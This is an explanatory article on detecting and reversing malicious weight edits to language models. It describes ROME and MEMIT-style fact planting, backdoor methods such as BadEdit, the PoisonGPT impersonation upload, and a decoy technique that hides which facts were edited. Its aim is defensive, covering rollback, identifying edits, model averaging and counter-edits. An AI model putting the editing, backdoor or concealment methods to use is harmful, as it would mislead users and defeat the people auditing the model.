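# Reversing malicious edits to language models and restoring what they knew before

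## What a weight edit changes and what counts as undoing it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine those predictions. Among other things, the weights encode facts. For example, GPT models reliably complete "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". In the early 2020s, researchers developed ways to change one such fact by altering a small part of the weights, without retraining. They call this knowledge editing, or model editing, and they intended it for corrections, such as updating the model when a country gets a new head of government. It works just as well for planting falsehoods. Undoing a planted edit can mean stopping the model from giving the planted answer or getting it to give its earlier answer again, and a repair can do the first without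 the second.

Several papers document the harm such edits cause. *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (2024) tested three editing methods on five models. Commonsense misinformation, such as "boiled garlic water cures COVID-19", was easier to inject than obscure scientific falsehoods, and injecting a single biased sentence increased bias in unrelated answers. *Position* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the safety risks of editing, collects further cases. Editing an unethical response into a model weakened its safety training on other topics, and false facts spread from edited models to unedited ones when they conversed. Other groups have used edits to install backdoors, which change a model's behaviour only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a bank's loan-screening model might approve every application that contains certain words. One backdoor method, BadEdit,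 needs as few as 15 poisoned examples and about two minutes. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) lists a newer method, DualEdit, whose backdoors also get past a model's safety fallback mechanisms.

An attacker needs little money and no access to the developer. Youssef and colleagues point out that anyone can download a public model from a platform such as Hugging Face, alter it, and upload it under a similar name with a claim of better performance. They add that nobody on the platform checks what changed. Whoever downloads that copy may later have to repair it.

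### The fact and the matrix that holds it

Researchers write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in the city of, Seattle). Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, write an edit as (s, r, o → o'), where o is the model's answer before the edit and o' its answer afterwards. In their benign example, the edit changes the model's answer to "The chancellor of Germany is" from Olaf Scholz to Friedrich Merz. A malicious edit has the same form, for example (Space Needle, is located in the city of, Seattle → Paris).

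A transformer, the type of network behind all these models, processes a prompt in layers. At every token position it keeps a vector called the hidden state. Each layer adds to this vector the output of attention, which carries information between positions, and the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which treats each position separately. The MLP has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the hidden state into a vector k. The second, W, turns k into the MLP's output, Wk.

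Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the parts of a language model that matter for recalling a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, three times on each of 1,000 factual prompts. The first run was normal. In the second, they added noise to the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one hidden state from the normal run. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points on average. At that position, the MLPs accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for only 1.6.

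On this evidence, they treated W in a middle layer as a lookup table. The key is the vector k that reaches W at the subject's last token. The value is the output Wk, which encodes what the model associates with that subject. Later layers use the value to produce an answer.

### The ROME update

In this view, changing a fact means making W return a different value for one key while leaving the values of all other keys nearly unchanged. Meng and colleagues call their method for doing this Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

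The editor first computes the key, k*. The vector that reaches W varies a little with the words before the subject, so ROME puts 50 short random texts in front of "Space Needle" and averages the results. Next comes the new value, v*. ROME searches by gradient descent for a vector that, when it stands in for the MLP's output at the subject's last token, makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty in the search keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to what it was, so that the thing remains a tower. No weight has changed up to this point. Then ROME changes W once:

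W' = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

W is the matrix before the edit and W' is the matrix after it. Wk* is the old value, which led to "Seattle", so the column vector v* − Wk* is the difference between the new value and the old one. C is the uncentred covariance matrix of keys in general, which ROME estimates from a sample of Wikipedia text, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. The raised T turns the column C⁻¹k* into a row. The denominator is a single number that scales the change.

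W' maps k* to v* because the row (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ times k* equals the denominator. The two cancel, leaving Wk* + v* − Wk*, which is v*. For any other key k, the edit changes the output by the same gap v* − Wk*, multiplied by (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*). The C⁻¹ is there to keep this factor small for typical keys, by steering the row away from directions that many keys share.

The change is a rank-one update, a column vector multiplied by a row vector, so each row of W shifts by some multiple of the same row vector. That row vector depends on k* and C, which a repairer who knows the subject can recompute because the edit changes nothing that comes before W. The column vector depends on the old value Wk*, which the edit has overwritten. A repairer without the original weights is therefore missing one number for each row of W, and has to estimate those numbers or use a method that doesn't need them.

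ROME's side effects are small enough that a user would struggle to notice them. Meng and colleagues tested it on 7,500 false statements from CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 that they built for the purpose. After the edit, GPT-2 XL rated the planted object above the true one every time, and for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, it preferred the right object 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before the edit. After ordinary fine-tuning on the false statement, it preferred the right object on those prompts only 40.4% of the time.

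The planted fact also affects free text. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine. But the edit does not change the reversed statement. The model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from the same statement with the Space Needle as its subject, so altering both takes two edits. A repairer testing a model therefore has to put the subject first, and should try more than one wording.

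### Three other editing methods

MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) stacks the keys of all the new facts into a matrix K₁ and the gaps between new and old values into a matrix R, then changes W by RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where C₀ corresponds to ROME's C. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires W' to return the new value exactly, while MEMIT minimizes the squared error over new and old facts together, which makes a batch possible. MEMIT also spreads the change equally over several layers, which are layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. After a single batch of 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave 96.7% of the new answers, compared with 21.0% after 10,000 ROME edits in a row.

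*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) does more to protect everything else. It collects the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia facts and finds the directions those keys hardly use. A projection matrix P then confines the edit to these directions, so the change to W multiplied by any of the preserved keys is practically zero. The formula is close to MEMIT's with P inserted. After 2,000 sequential edits to Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, the planted answers held in 98.9% of CounterFact cases, against 65.7% for MEMIT.

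MEND, introduced by Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, instead starts from the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning on the new answer would use to update the weights. For a single token, that gradient is also a column times a row. MEND passes the two vectors through small auxiliary networks, which return adjusted ones, and subtracts their product from W. The auxiliary networks are trained beforehand on practice edits to produce changes that carry over to rephrased questions and leave unrelated ones alone. This training requires the most computation, and afterwards an edit takes seconds.

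The number of weight matrices an edit changes depends on the editing method. In Youssef and colleagues' experiments on reversing edits, ROME changed one matrix, MEMIT and AlphaEdit changed five each, and MEND changed six.

### Splitting a matrix into pieces

Several repairs rely on singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits any matrix M into a sum of rank-one pieces:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

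Each u and each v is a column vector of length one, and v is unrelated to ROME's v*. The singular values σ run from largest to smallest and give the size of each piece, called a singular component. Leaving out the k largest components and adding up the rest gives a bottom-rank approximation, where k is now a count rather than a key vector. Setting k = 0 leaves the matrix unchanged, and k = 1 removes only the largest component.

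A ROME update adds a single rank-one matrix to W. If that matrix is much larger than any component of W, the first component of the edited matrix W' will be close to it, and deleting that component removes most of the edit along with whatever else the component held. If the update is small relative to W, it mixes into several components, and deleting any one of them won't isolate it. MEMIT and AlphaEdit also make a rank-one change to each matrix when they insert one fact, but inserting a batch of a thousand facts can produce a change of rank up to a thousand. SVD requires only the edited matrix, which makes it appealing to a repairer who has nothing else.

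### Removal and restoration

Removal means that the model no longer gives the planted answer, while restoration means that it gives the answer it gave before the edit. In the reversal experiments of Youssef and colleagues, the unedited GPT-2 XL completed "National Highway 45 is located in the country of" with "Georgia". The edit changed this to "Venezuela". After the repair the model's answer was "Mexico", so the repair had removed the planted answer without restoring the original one.

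Restoring a model means bringing back its own earlier output, whether or not that output was true or even a good answer. "Georgia, in the state" was a poor answer, but it is still what a restoration should recover. Restoring the German example would bring back Olaf Scholz. For "The Evaporators was created in the country of", GPT-2 XL had originally continued "the same name, and", and a full restoration brings that back too. Reversing an edit therefore differs from unlearning, in which a developer only wants to remove some piece of knowledge. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, where reversing an edit also aims to bring back the original behaviour.

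Removing the edit is easier than restoring the original answer, as the ROME formula shows. Many values at the key k* will stop the model from saying "Paris", but only values fairly close to the old Wk* will make it say "Seattle".

Editing accuracy is the share of edited prompts on which the repaired model's output matches the planted answer. It starts near 100%, and a good repair lowers it. Reversal accuracy is the share on which the repaired model's next token matches the original model's. It starts near zero, and a good repair raises it. The two can add up to less than 100% because the repaired model sometimes gives an answer that is neither the planted one nor the original, as with National Highway 45.

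The third measure, KL divergence, looks beyond the top answer to the whole list of probabilities. For each possible next token, take the logarithm of its probability in the original model, subtract the logarithm of its probability in the repaired model, and weight the difference by the original probability. The sum is zero when the two models agree completely and grows as they part. The following probabilities are invented, with only three possible answers and natural logarithms, for a Space Needle edit and two attempts at repair:

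| Model | Seattle | Portland | Paris | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Edited | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 3.76 |
| Partial repair | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Better repair | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Both repairs reduce editing accuracy to zero on this prompt. The partial repair closes about nine tenths of the KL gap, but its reversal accuracy is still zero because the model now outputs "Portland". KL divergence can therefore fall a lot even when the answer is wrong.

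Reversal accuracy can also mislead, because it compares only the first token of each output. In the same set of examples, the original GPT-2 XL called David Beckham a professional "soccer player" and the repaired model called him a "footballer", which counts as a miss. When asked where Malha is, the original GPT-J began its answer with "the state of São" and the repaired model began with "the north of the country", which counts as a match because both start with "the".

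Another limitation of reversal accuracy and KL divergence is that computing them requires the original model. Researchers have it because they made the edit themselves, but someone repairing a model in practice usually does not, and can at best check that the planted answer is gone.

### Four situations of a repairer

How much a repairer can hope for depends on what they have in hand.

Repair is easiest when the repairer has a copy of the original weights. Subtracting W from W' gives the edit exactly, and copying the old matrix back undoes it for every prompt, including untested ones. The remaining difficulties are establishing that the copy can be trusted and keeping any legitimate changes made since it was saved.

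Another repairer lacks the original model but knows which facts the attacker altered. Jiang and colleagues study this setting, assuming a list of suspect subject–relation pairs and no editing history. The model may also contain useful edits that should stay. The repairer can query the model to get the planted answer and, for a public fact, easily look up the true one, but still doesn't know what this particular model used to say. The repairer also needs a way to obtain the list. Existing detectors can classify a given fact as edited or unedited, but they need candidate facts to check, an assumption Youssef and colleagues call "highly impractical".

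Youssef and colleagues also studied a harder problem, in which the repairer knows only that someone edited the model. The repairer has the edited matrix and the model's other weights, but not the original matrix or the edit's subject, relation, original object or planted object. To recover the planted object, they took 600 matrices, each carrying a different known ROME edit, and put them into the model one at a time. They trained the other weights in one layer so that the model would output the planted object in response to five fixed dummy tokens. On edits not seen in training, the tuned model output the planted object in 88% to over 99% of cases, depending on the model and on which of two ROME variants made the edit. On AlphaEdit edits, it succeeded in under 3% of cases. The training edits all started from the clean matrix. A repairer who has only the tampered matrix would have to make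 training edits on top of the attacker's, and these results don't cover that case.

Knowing the object narrows the search but does not fully identify the edit. A simple classifier on the edited matrices could also predict the relation. It was right in 92% to 99% of cases when choosing between two relations, but in only 27% on Llama 3 when choosing among thirty, where chance would be under 4%.

The last case is a repairer who only suspects an edit, perhaps because the model came from an unfamiliar account, and must first establish whether there is one. Some edits are detectable from the weights alone. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, more than 80% of the rows of a ROME update point in the same direction. This makes the rows of the edited matrix far more similar to each other than those of matrices in neighbouring layers, so the edited matrix is easy to identify without the original. In Llama 3, the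 update's rows split about evenly between two opposite directions, and Youssef and colleagues found no significant increase in similarity.

In a second test that does not depend on this, they gave the model 100 random passages from Wikipedia, removed between 0 and 15 of the largest singular components from a matrix, and counted how many different continuations each passage produced. Edited matrices produced more than unedited ones, averaging 2.46 against 1.37 for GPT-J and 1.84 against 1.36 for Llama 3. The gap for Llama 3 is narrow, and someone repairing a single suspicious model has no unedited figure for comparison. The unedited averages are also above 1, which means that removing large components changed some of the model's text even when nobody had tampered with the matrix. A repair made on suspicion alone can therefore change the output of a model that was never edited.

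## Going back to trusted weights: the PoisonGPT model

In 2023, the company Mithril Security planted a false fact in an open model and published it under a misleading name, to warn people about this kind of tampering. Huynh and Hardouin describe the method in *PoisonGPT*. They started from GPT-J, which the research group EleutherAI had released on Hugging Face, and used ROME to edit it with a request of a few lines. The prompt was "The {} was", the subject was "first man who landed on the moon", and the new object was "Yuri Gagarin". They uploaded the edited model to a Hugging Face account called EleuterAI, the real name without the "h".

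According to the AI Incident Database, the page warned users that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was only for research, but did not reveal the planted falsehood. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril publicly admitted that the model was malicious.

Huynh and Hardouin also ran both models on ToxiGen, a benchmark of toxic language, and found a difference of only 0.1% in accuracy. This is weak evidence that the edit had no side effects, because ToxiGen doesn't test knowledge of space history. But it shows that a platform screening uploads with such a benchmark would have accepted the edited model.

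### Rollback step by step

The post doesn't cover repair, but PoisonGPT is easy to repair because the original GPT-J is public. Only EleutherAI's administrators can upload to its account, so a copy from there can serve as the reference weights. The quickest repair is to delete the edited copy and download the original. Comparing the two first is useful if the user wants to know what changed, or if the edited copy contains other changes that should stay.

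The user first computes the file's checksum, a short string derived from every byte of the file. With a modern method such as SHA-256, two different files practically never produce the same checksum. The user has to compare it with one from EleutherAI, since an attacker can publish a correct checksum for a tampered file. If the two match, the file is genuine, but a mismatch shows only that some byte is different, which also happens when someone saves identical weights in another file format.

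The user next loads both models in the same number format and computes D = W' − W for each pair of tensors with the same name. A tensor is a named array of numbers, such as the matrix W of one layer. After a single ROME edit, D is zero everywhere except in one matrix, which in GPT-J has 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns. This is about 67 million numbers out of 6 billion, so the comparison narrows the search to roughly 1% of the model. If D has a rank above one, or if several tensors changed, the attacker did something other than a single ROME edit.

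The user then copies the genuine matrix over the changed one. Copying is better than subtracting D from W', because rounding in the subtraction might make the last digits wrong. A second comparison should give zero for every tensor. The tokenizer, the configuration and any program code that came with the model need the same check, since changes to them can also alter the output.

The repaired model has the same weights as GPT-J, so its KL divergence from the original is zero and its reversal accuracy is 100%. Rollback also undoes every other change to that matrix, including any legitimate correction made with ROME.

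The ROME code that Mithril ran returns the edited model together with the original weights it replaced. When the attack finished, the attacker therefore still had in memory the weights needed to undo the edit exactly, but the victim has to get those weights from somewhere else.

### Identifying the planted fact from the difference

Rollback doesn't require knowing which fact the attacker changed, but there are good reasons to find out. A school that used the model in a history chatbot would want to know which of the chatbot's answers were false. Someone who wants to undo one edit and keep others needs a list of the edited facts.

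*Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows how to get such a list from D. The paper, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, introduces the method, KSTER, as a privacy attack. A developer edits a private fact, such as someone's phone number, out of a model, and an attacker with the versions from before and after the edit works out what the developer wanted to hide. A repairer with a clean copy and a tampered copy is in the same position, and can use KSTER to find out what the tamperer planted.

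The method relies on the fact that the rows of an update depend on the keys of the edited subjects. For ROME, multiplying D by the covariance matrix C cancels the C⁻¹ in the update:

DC = (v* − Wk*)k*ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Each row of DC is a multiple of k*, the key of the edited subject. The repairer runs the clean model on a list of candidate subjects, placing each one in a generic sentence such as "The mother tongue of {} is", and records its key. The candidate whose key is closest in direction to k* is probably the edited subject. A generic sentence is good enough because the key varies little with the wording.

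A similar method finds the subjects of a MEMIT batch. The rank of D gives the number of edits, N, although rounding in stored weights adds tiny components that the repairer has to ignore. The rows of DC₀ are mixtures of the N edited keys, and SVD finds N directions, the columns of V, that span the same space. Each candidate key k gets the score ‖Vᵀk‖ / ‖k‖, the fraction of its length that lies in that space. The N highest-scoring candidates give the subjects. For AlphaEdit, whose projection P discards part of each key, the repairer applies P to the candidates first.

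In its second stage, KSTER looks for the edited prompt by testing a list of candidates for each recovered subject. An edited model usually gives its planted answer a probability close to 1, so the entropy of its next-token probabilities, a measure of uncertainty, drops sharply on the edited prompt. KSTER ranks the candidates by the drop in entropy from the clean model to the edited one, divided by the edited model's entropy.

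Sun and colleagues tested KSTER on GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with 2,000 candidate subjects and 1,000 candidate prompts. The facts came from CounterFact and zsRE, a question-answering dataset. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the three models after a batch of 100 MEMIT edits.

| What KSTER recovered | CounterFact | zsRE |
|---|---|---|
| Edited subject | 94–99% | 98–99% |
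| Exact prompt, first guess | 47–51% | 8–33% |
| Exact prompt, among 20 guesses | 94–99% | 55–83% |
| Original answer, first guess | 32–35% | 7–28% |
| Original answer, among 20 guesses | 74–81% | 42–65% |

The strongest result is in identifying the subjects of the edits. Extending the candidate list to 10 million names lowered recall by at most 3%. Comparing only the two models' outputs did much worse on large batches. For 100 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 3 on zsRE, it found 43% of the subjects, compared with 99% using the weights. KSTER also found the subject of every ROME edit, but these figures come from five single-edit runs for each model and dataset.

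The lower rates for prompts matter less to a repairer than to someone stealing secrets, because a repairer who knows the subject can ask both models many questions about it and compare the answers. Some wrong guesses are also useful. For the band Anaal Nathrakh, the edited prompt "that was created in" ranked only 17th, behind prompts such as "The headquarters of {} is in". The edit had made the model more certain about those prompts too, so they are worth checking.

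KSTER can only find subjects on its candidate list, so a list of people's names would miss PoisonGPT's edited subject, the phrase "first man who landed on the moon". KSTER also requires the clean weights, an estimate of C, and knowledge of the editing method. C is easy to estimate, since 100 text samples were enough for MEMIT.

An editor can also hide which subjects were edited. Sun and colleagues propose mixing the keys of unrelated decoy subjects into the update while preserving its effect on the real ones. With 100 MEMIT edits, the real subjects' average rank among the 2,000 candidates was 51 without decoys, which is about the best possible, and 394 when decoys were mixed in strongly. The edits still worked 96% of the time. Sun and colleagues intend the defence for developers protecting private data, but someone planting falsehoods could use it too. Decoys would not hinder a rollback,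 which replaces the matrix regardless of the update.

### When there is no usable reference

Rollback is impossible if nobody kept a trusted copy. Huynh and Hardouin point out that even someone who could afford to retrain the model on the same data would find it practically impossible to get the same weights, because of randomness in the hardware and software. This affects private models most, because a company may have kept only the latest version of its own weights. A backup also has to predate the attack, and a matching checksum can't establish that, because it only shows that two files are the same. Mithril had a commercial interest in describing this gap, since it was building a product called AICert to link weights cryptographically to the data and code that produced them, but the gap is real.

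Converted files are harder to compare with the reference. Another program may store the same tensors under different names, rotate a matrix, or merge several into one. The user can undo these changes or, more simply, convert the reference in the same way. But quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory, loses information. If a format keeps only multiples of 0.1, a weight of 0.32 becomes 0.3. An edit that raised the weight to 0.34 would disappear in the rounding, while an edit to 0.36 would appear as a jump to 0.4. Nearly every tensor in the quantised model also differs from the full-precision reference, mostly because of rounding.

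If the user knows which program and settings produced the quantised file, they can quantise the reference in the same way and compare the two. Otherwise, they can still replace the whole model with a quantised copy of the reference, but they can't cleanly isolate the edit.

Checking a model of unknown origin starts with finding the base model to compare it with. The shapes of its tensors rule out most public models. If someone only edited the model, almost all of its tensors will exactly match those of the right base, which identifies it. If someone fine-tuned it afterwards, every tensor may differ from the corresponding tensor in every candidate.

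### When someone has trained the edited model further

Suppose the school fine-tuned PoisonGPT on its own teaching material before anyone noticed the edit. Going back to GPT-J would throw this work away. If the school still has the edited model as it was before the fine-tuning, it can compute

θ_repaired = θ_clean + (θ_tuned − θ_edited)

where θ stands for all the weights of a model. The bracket contains the change that training made, which *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) calls a task vector. As an invented example, a weight might be 0.50 in GPT-J, 0.62 after the edit and 0.65 after training. The repaired weight is then 0.50 + (0.65 − 0.62) = 0.53. Outside the edited matrix, the clean and edited weights are equal, so the repaired model keeps its tuned values there. Without the edited copy, the school can compute only θ_tuned − θ_clean, in which the edit and the training are mixed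 together.

The arithmetic removes the edit from the weights exactly, but this doesn't determine how the model will behave. Each training step depended on the edited model's outputs at that moment, so the same lessons would have changed a clean model differently. This matters most near the planted fact, where the gap between the planted and old values is g = v* − Wk*. If the teaching material covered the real moon landing, training may have cancelled, say, 60% of that gap. If it did so within the edited matrix, the training change maps k* to −0.6g, and the repaired matrix returns Wk* − 0.6g. This overshoots the original value, and the model may give some third answer. If the school instead generated practice questions with the edited model, the training change may itself teach the Gagarin answer, and adding it to GPT-J would plant the falsehood again.

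Moving a training change to another base model works in some cases. *PortLLM* (Khan, Li and colleagues, 2024) carried such changes over to updated versions of language models without retraining, with results comparable to fine-tuning with LoRA, a common method that trains a small low-rank addition to the weights. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, warn that simply adding the change may fail when the two bases differ a lot, for example because they started from different random weights. Two networks can do the same computation with their internal units in a different order, so a change meant for one unit may land on an unrelated one. Their method reorders the units of one base to match the other before adding the change. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) uses the new base's gradients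 to filter the change, and *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) is a more recent attempt at the same problem.

The school's case is easier than theirs, because GPT-J and PoisonGPT differ in a single matrix and their units are in the same order. Plain addition is a reasonable first try. The school should then ask the moon question in several wordings and check that the model still does what it was fine-tuned to do. If the school kept the teaching material, fine-tuning the genuine GPT-J again is safer, because the new training starts from weights without the planted fact.

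### Averaging with a trusted or sibling model

Another option is to average the edited model with a clean one. If E is the edit and α is the share of the clean model, the average is

αθ_clean + (1 − α)θ_edited = θ_clean + (1 − α)E

so at α = 0.5, half of the edit remains. Whether the model still gives the planted answer depends on whether the remaining half is enough to tip the output. It can be. *Model Merging for Knowledge Editing* (2025) uses the same formula for the opposite purpose, averaging a model that has learned new facts with its base in order to recover general ability while keeping the facts.

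Someone who has the genuine GPT-J has no reason to average models, since rolling back to it removes the whole edit. Averaging can help someone who has no trusted copy but can find sibling models, which other people fine-tuned from the same base for the same task. Averaging the weights of n models shrinks a change found in only one of them to 1/n of its size. The average also includes the siblings' own training changes, so it does not restore the earlier model.

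Most of the evidence comes from work on backdoors in text classifiers. An early method, *Fine-mixing* (2022), replaced part of a backdoored model's weights with those of the clean pretrained model and then fine-tuned the mixture on a little clean data. Using a larger share of clean weights removed more of the backdoor but lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, skipped the fine-tuning and only averaged model weights. They trained BERT, a small language model, to judge whether film reviews were positive, and poisoned 20% of the training examples so that a trigger would force the verdict "negative". They made one backdoored model for each of five kinds of trigger, including rare words (BadNet), an inserted sentence (InsertSent) and subtle rewording. The table gives the attack success rate in percent. The six-model average combines the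 clean model with all five backdoored ones.

| Attack | Backdoored model alone | Averaged with one clean model | Average of six models | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 100.0 | 59.3 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| InsertSent | 100.0 | 34.7 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Syntactic | 95.7 | 38.5 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| LWS | 97.9 | 66.1 | 32.0 | 21.5 |
| BITE | 81.5 | 58.0 | 47.5 | 41.4 |

The last column shows the lowest attack success rate a defense can realistically reach, because a clean model also misjudges some of the altered reviews. Mixing in one clean model left every backdoor working at least a third of the time. Mixing six models brought the rate close to that minimum for most attacks, even though five of them were backdoored, because each backdoor made up only a sixth of the mixture. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at about 93%.

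The models have to be well matched. The method requires them to share an architecture and a task, and when the clean model had been trained on a different set of film reviews, the BadNet attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time. When the backdoored model had trained for nine rounds and the clean one for three, the attack succeeded 67.3% of the time. The number of models matters in more recent work too. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the success rate fell from 91.67% with two merged models to 0% with seven.

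Finding that many siblings is often unrealistic. *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (Li, Arora and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that can work with two. It builds a new model by taking each weight matrix whole from one parent or the other, in a pattern chosen so that neighbouring matrices tend to come from different parents. This breaks up a backdoor that depends on several matrices working together. When a larger relative of BERT with a BadNet backdoor was combined with one clean model, the attack's success rate was 12.2% after switching and 39.3% after averaging, and accuracy was the same. The method needs 20 to 50 clean examples per class to choose among the candidate models.

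These experiments measured attack success and accuracy on ordinary inputs. They did not compare the merged model's answers with those the model gave before the attack, so they are evidence only about removing attacks, not restoring the original answers. They also mainly tested backdoors from poisoned training data, whereas a ROME edit changes a single matrix. Switching would either remove the edit completely or keep it at full strength, depending on which parent supplied that matrix, and averaging would always leave part of it in place.

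## Editing the fact back: the edit-and-restore experiment

A repairer with no trusted copy of the weights and no sibling models to average with can still use the attacker's editing method. For PoisonGPT, this means running ROME again with the same prompt and subject, but with "Neil Armstrong" as the new object. This counter-edit takes as little compute as the attack, and the model will very probably answer "Neil Armstrong" afterwards. How much else returns to its earlier state depends on how closely the new change to the matrix cancels the old one.

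### When a counter-edit cancels the attack

The ROME update is easier to handle in a shorter form:

W' = W + g aᵀ, where g = v* − Wk* and a = C⁻¹k* / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Here g is the gap between the planted value and the old one, and the scaling of a ensures that aᵀk* = 1. A counter-edit applies the same formula to the edited matrix, with a key q and a target value t that the repairer supplies:

W'' = W' + (t − W'q) bᵀ, where b = C⁻¹q / (qᵀC⁻¹q)

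If the repairer uses the attacker's key (q = k*), the same C, and the old value as the target (t = Wk*), then b equals a. The edited matrix W' maps k* to v*, so t − W'q = Wk* − v* = −g. The counter-edit therefore adds −g aᵀ, which cancels the attack, and W'' = W. This restores the model's original behavior on every prompt, as a rollback would.

A mistake in the target, in C or in the key leaves something behind, and each does a different kind of damage.

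If the target differs from the old value by some error e, the result is W'' = W + e aᵀ. This looks like a small ROME edit of the same fact, with e in place of the gap.

If the repairer estimates C differently from the attacker, b no longer equals a, but bᵀk* is still 1. The result is W'' = W + g(a − b)ᵀ. For k*, aᵀk* and bᵀk* cancel, so the edited fact is restored exactly. The outputs for other keys shift by a multiple of g, including for keys that the attack barely affected.

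Suppose the repairer uses the wrong key q but supplies the correct old value for it, t = Wq. The repaired matrix is then W'' = W + g(a − (aᵀq)b)ᵀ. It returns the old value for q, but for k* a share 1 − (aᵀq)(bᵀk*) of the gap g remains. When C is the identity matrix, (aᵀq)(bᵀk*) is the squared cosine of the angle between q and k*.

A 2 × 2 matrix is enough to show all of this. Let W = [[2, 0], [0, 1]], written row by row, let C be the identity, and let the edited subject have the key k* = (1, 0). The old value is (2, 0). The attacker plants v* = (0, 3), so the gap is (−2, 3) and the edited matrix is [[0, 0], [3, 1]].

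Now the repairer uses the key (0.8, 0.6). The original matrix returns (1.6, 0.6) for this key and the edited one returns (0, 3), so the counter-edit has to add (1.6, −2.4). Multiplying this column by the row (0.8, 0.6) gives [[1.28, 0.96], [−1.92, −1.44]], and adding that to the edited matrix gives the last row of the table. For the row with the wrong C, the repairer used C = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]].

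| State of the matrix | Matrix | Output for the edited key (1, 0) | Output for another key (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | [[2, 0], [0, 1]] | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| After the attack | [[0, 0], [3, 1]] | (0, 3) | (0, 1) |
| Exact counter-edit | [[2, 0], [0, 1]] | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Target (1.8, 0.3) instead of (2, 0) | [[1.8, 0], [0.3, 1]] | (1.8, 0.3) | (0, 1) |
| Wrong C | [[2, −1], [0, 2.5]] | (2, 0) | (−1, 2.5) |
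| Key (0.8, 0.6) instead of (1, 0) | [[1.28, 0.96], [1.08, −0.44]] | (1.28, 1.08) | (0.96, −0.44) |

With the wrong key, the counter-edit closes only 64% of the gap at the edited key. It also damages the output at the key (0, 1), which the attack had left alone, moving it by 48% of the length of the gap.

A cosine of 0.8 between the two keys is a large error. Even at 0.99, where only 2% of the gap remains at k*, the output for a key at right angles to k* can move by 14% of the gap. Real keys have thousands of entries, so few will lie in exactly the wrong direction, and the harm to any one fact is probably small. But testing only the repaired fact won't detect this harm.

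### Why a real counter-edit misses

The repairer's recomputed key will differ from the attacker's because ROME averages it over new random texts in each run, but the difference should be small. Wording the subject differently is a bigger risk. "First person to walk on the moon" ends in the same word as PoisonGPT's "first man who landed on the moon", but the vector at "moon" also depends on the words before it. With "Neil Armstrong" as the subject, the counter-edit would use an entirely different key.

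The target is harder to get right. Without the old value Wk*, the repairer has to use ROME to search for one that makes the model answer "Seattle", and many values do. ROME also penalizes changes to the continuation of "Space Needle is a", but in a counter-edit it measures those changes against the tampered model. If the attack had led that model to write "a tower in Paris", the penalty would push the search towards the attacker's version.

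The search also tends to overshoot, because it maximises the answer's probability instead of aiming for its original value. Suppose a counter-edit in the invented Space Needle example gives Seattle a probability of 0.98 instead of the original 0.80, and Portland and Paris 0.01 each. The answer is right, but the KL divergence from the original distribution is 0.32, nearly as high as the 0.34 of the partial repair that answered "Portland".

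The repairer also has to choose the right layer. Meng and colleagues conjecture that any middle layer could store a given fact, so a counter-edit in a neighbouring layer may well bring "Seattle" back. But the attacker's update would still be in the weights alongside the counter-edit, and a prompt that activates only the attacker's update could produce "Paris" again.

A counter-edit doesn't fully reverse a MEMIT edit, even when the key, the target and C₀ are all exact. MEMIT balances the new fact against existing ones, so the edited matrix's output for the key falls short of the target value. For a single fact with key k, let c = kᵀC₀⁻¹k. The attack closes c/(1 + c) of the gap between the original value and its target, and the counter-edit leaves 1/(1 + c) of the attack's update. If the attack closed 90% of the gap, so that c = 9, a tenth of the update remains. Another counter-edit with the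 same target would reduce it to a hundredth.

### The Round-Edit experiment

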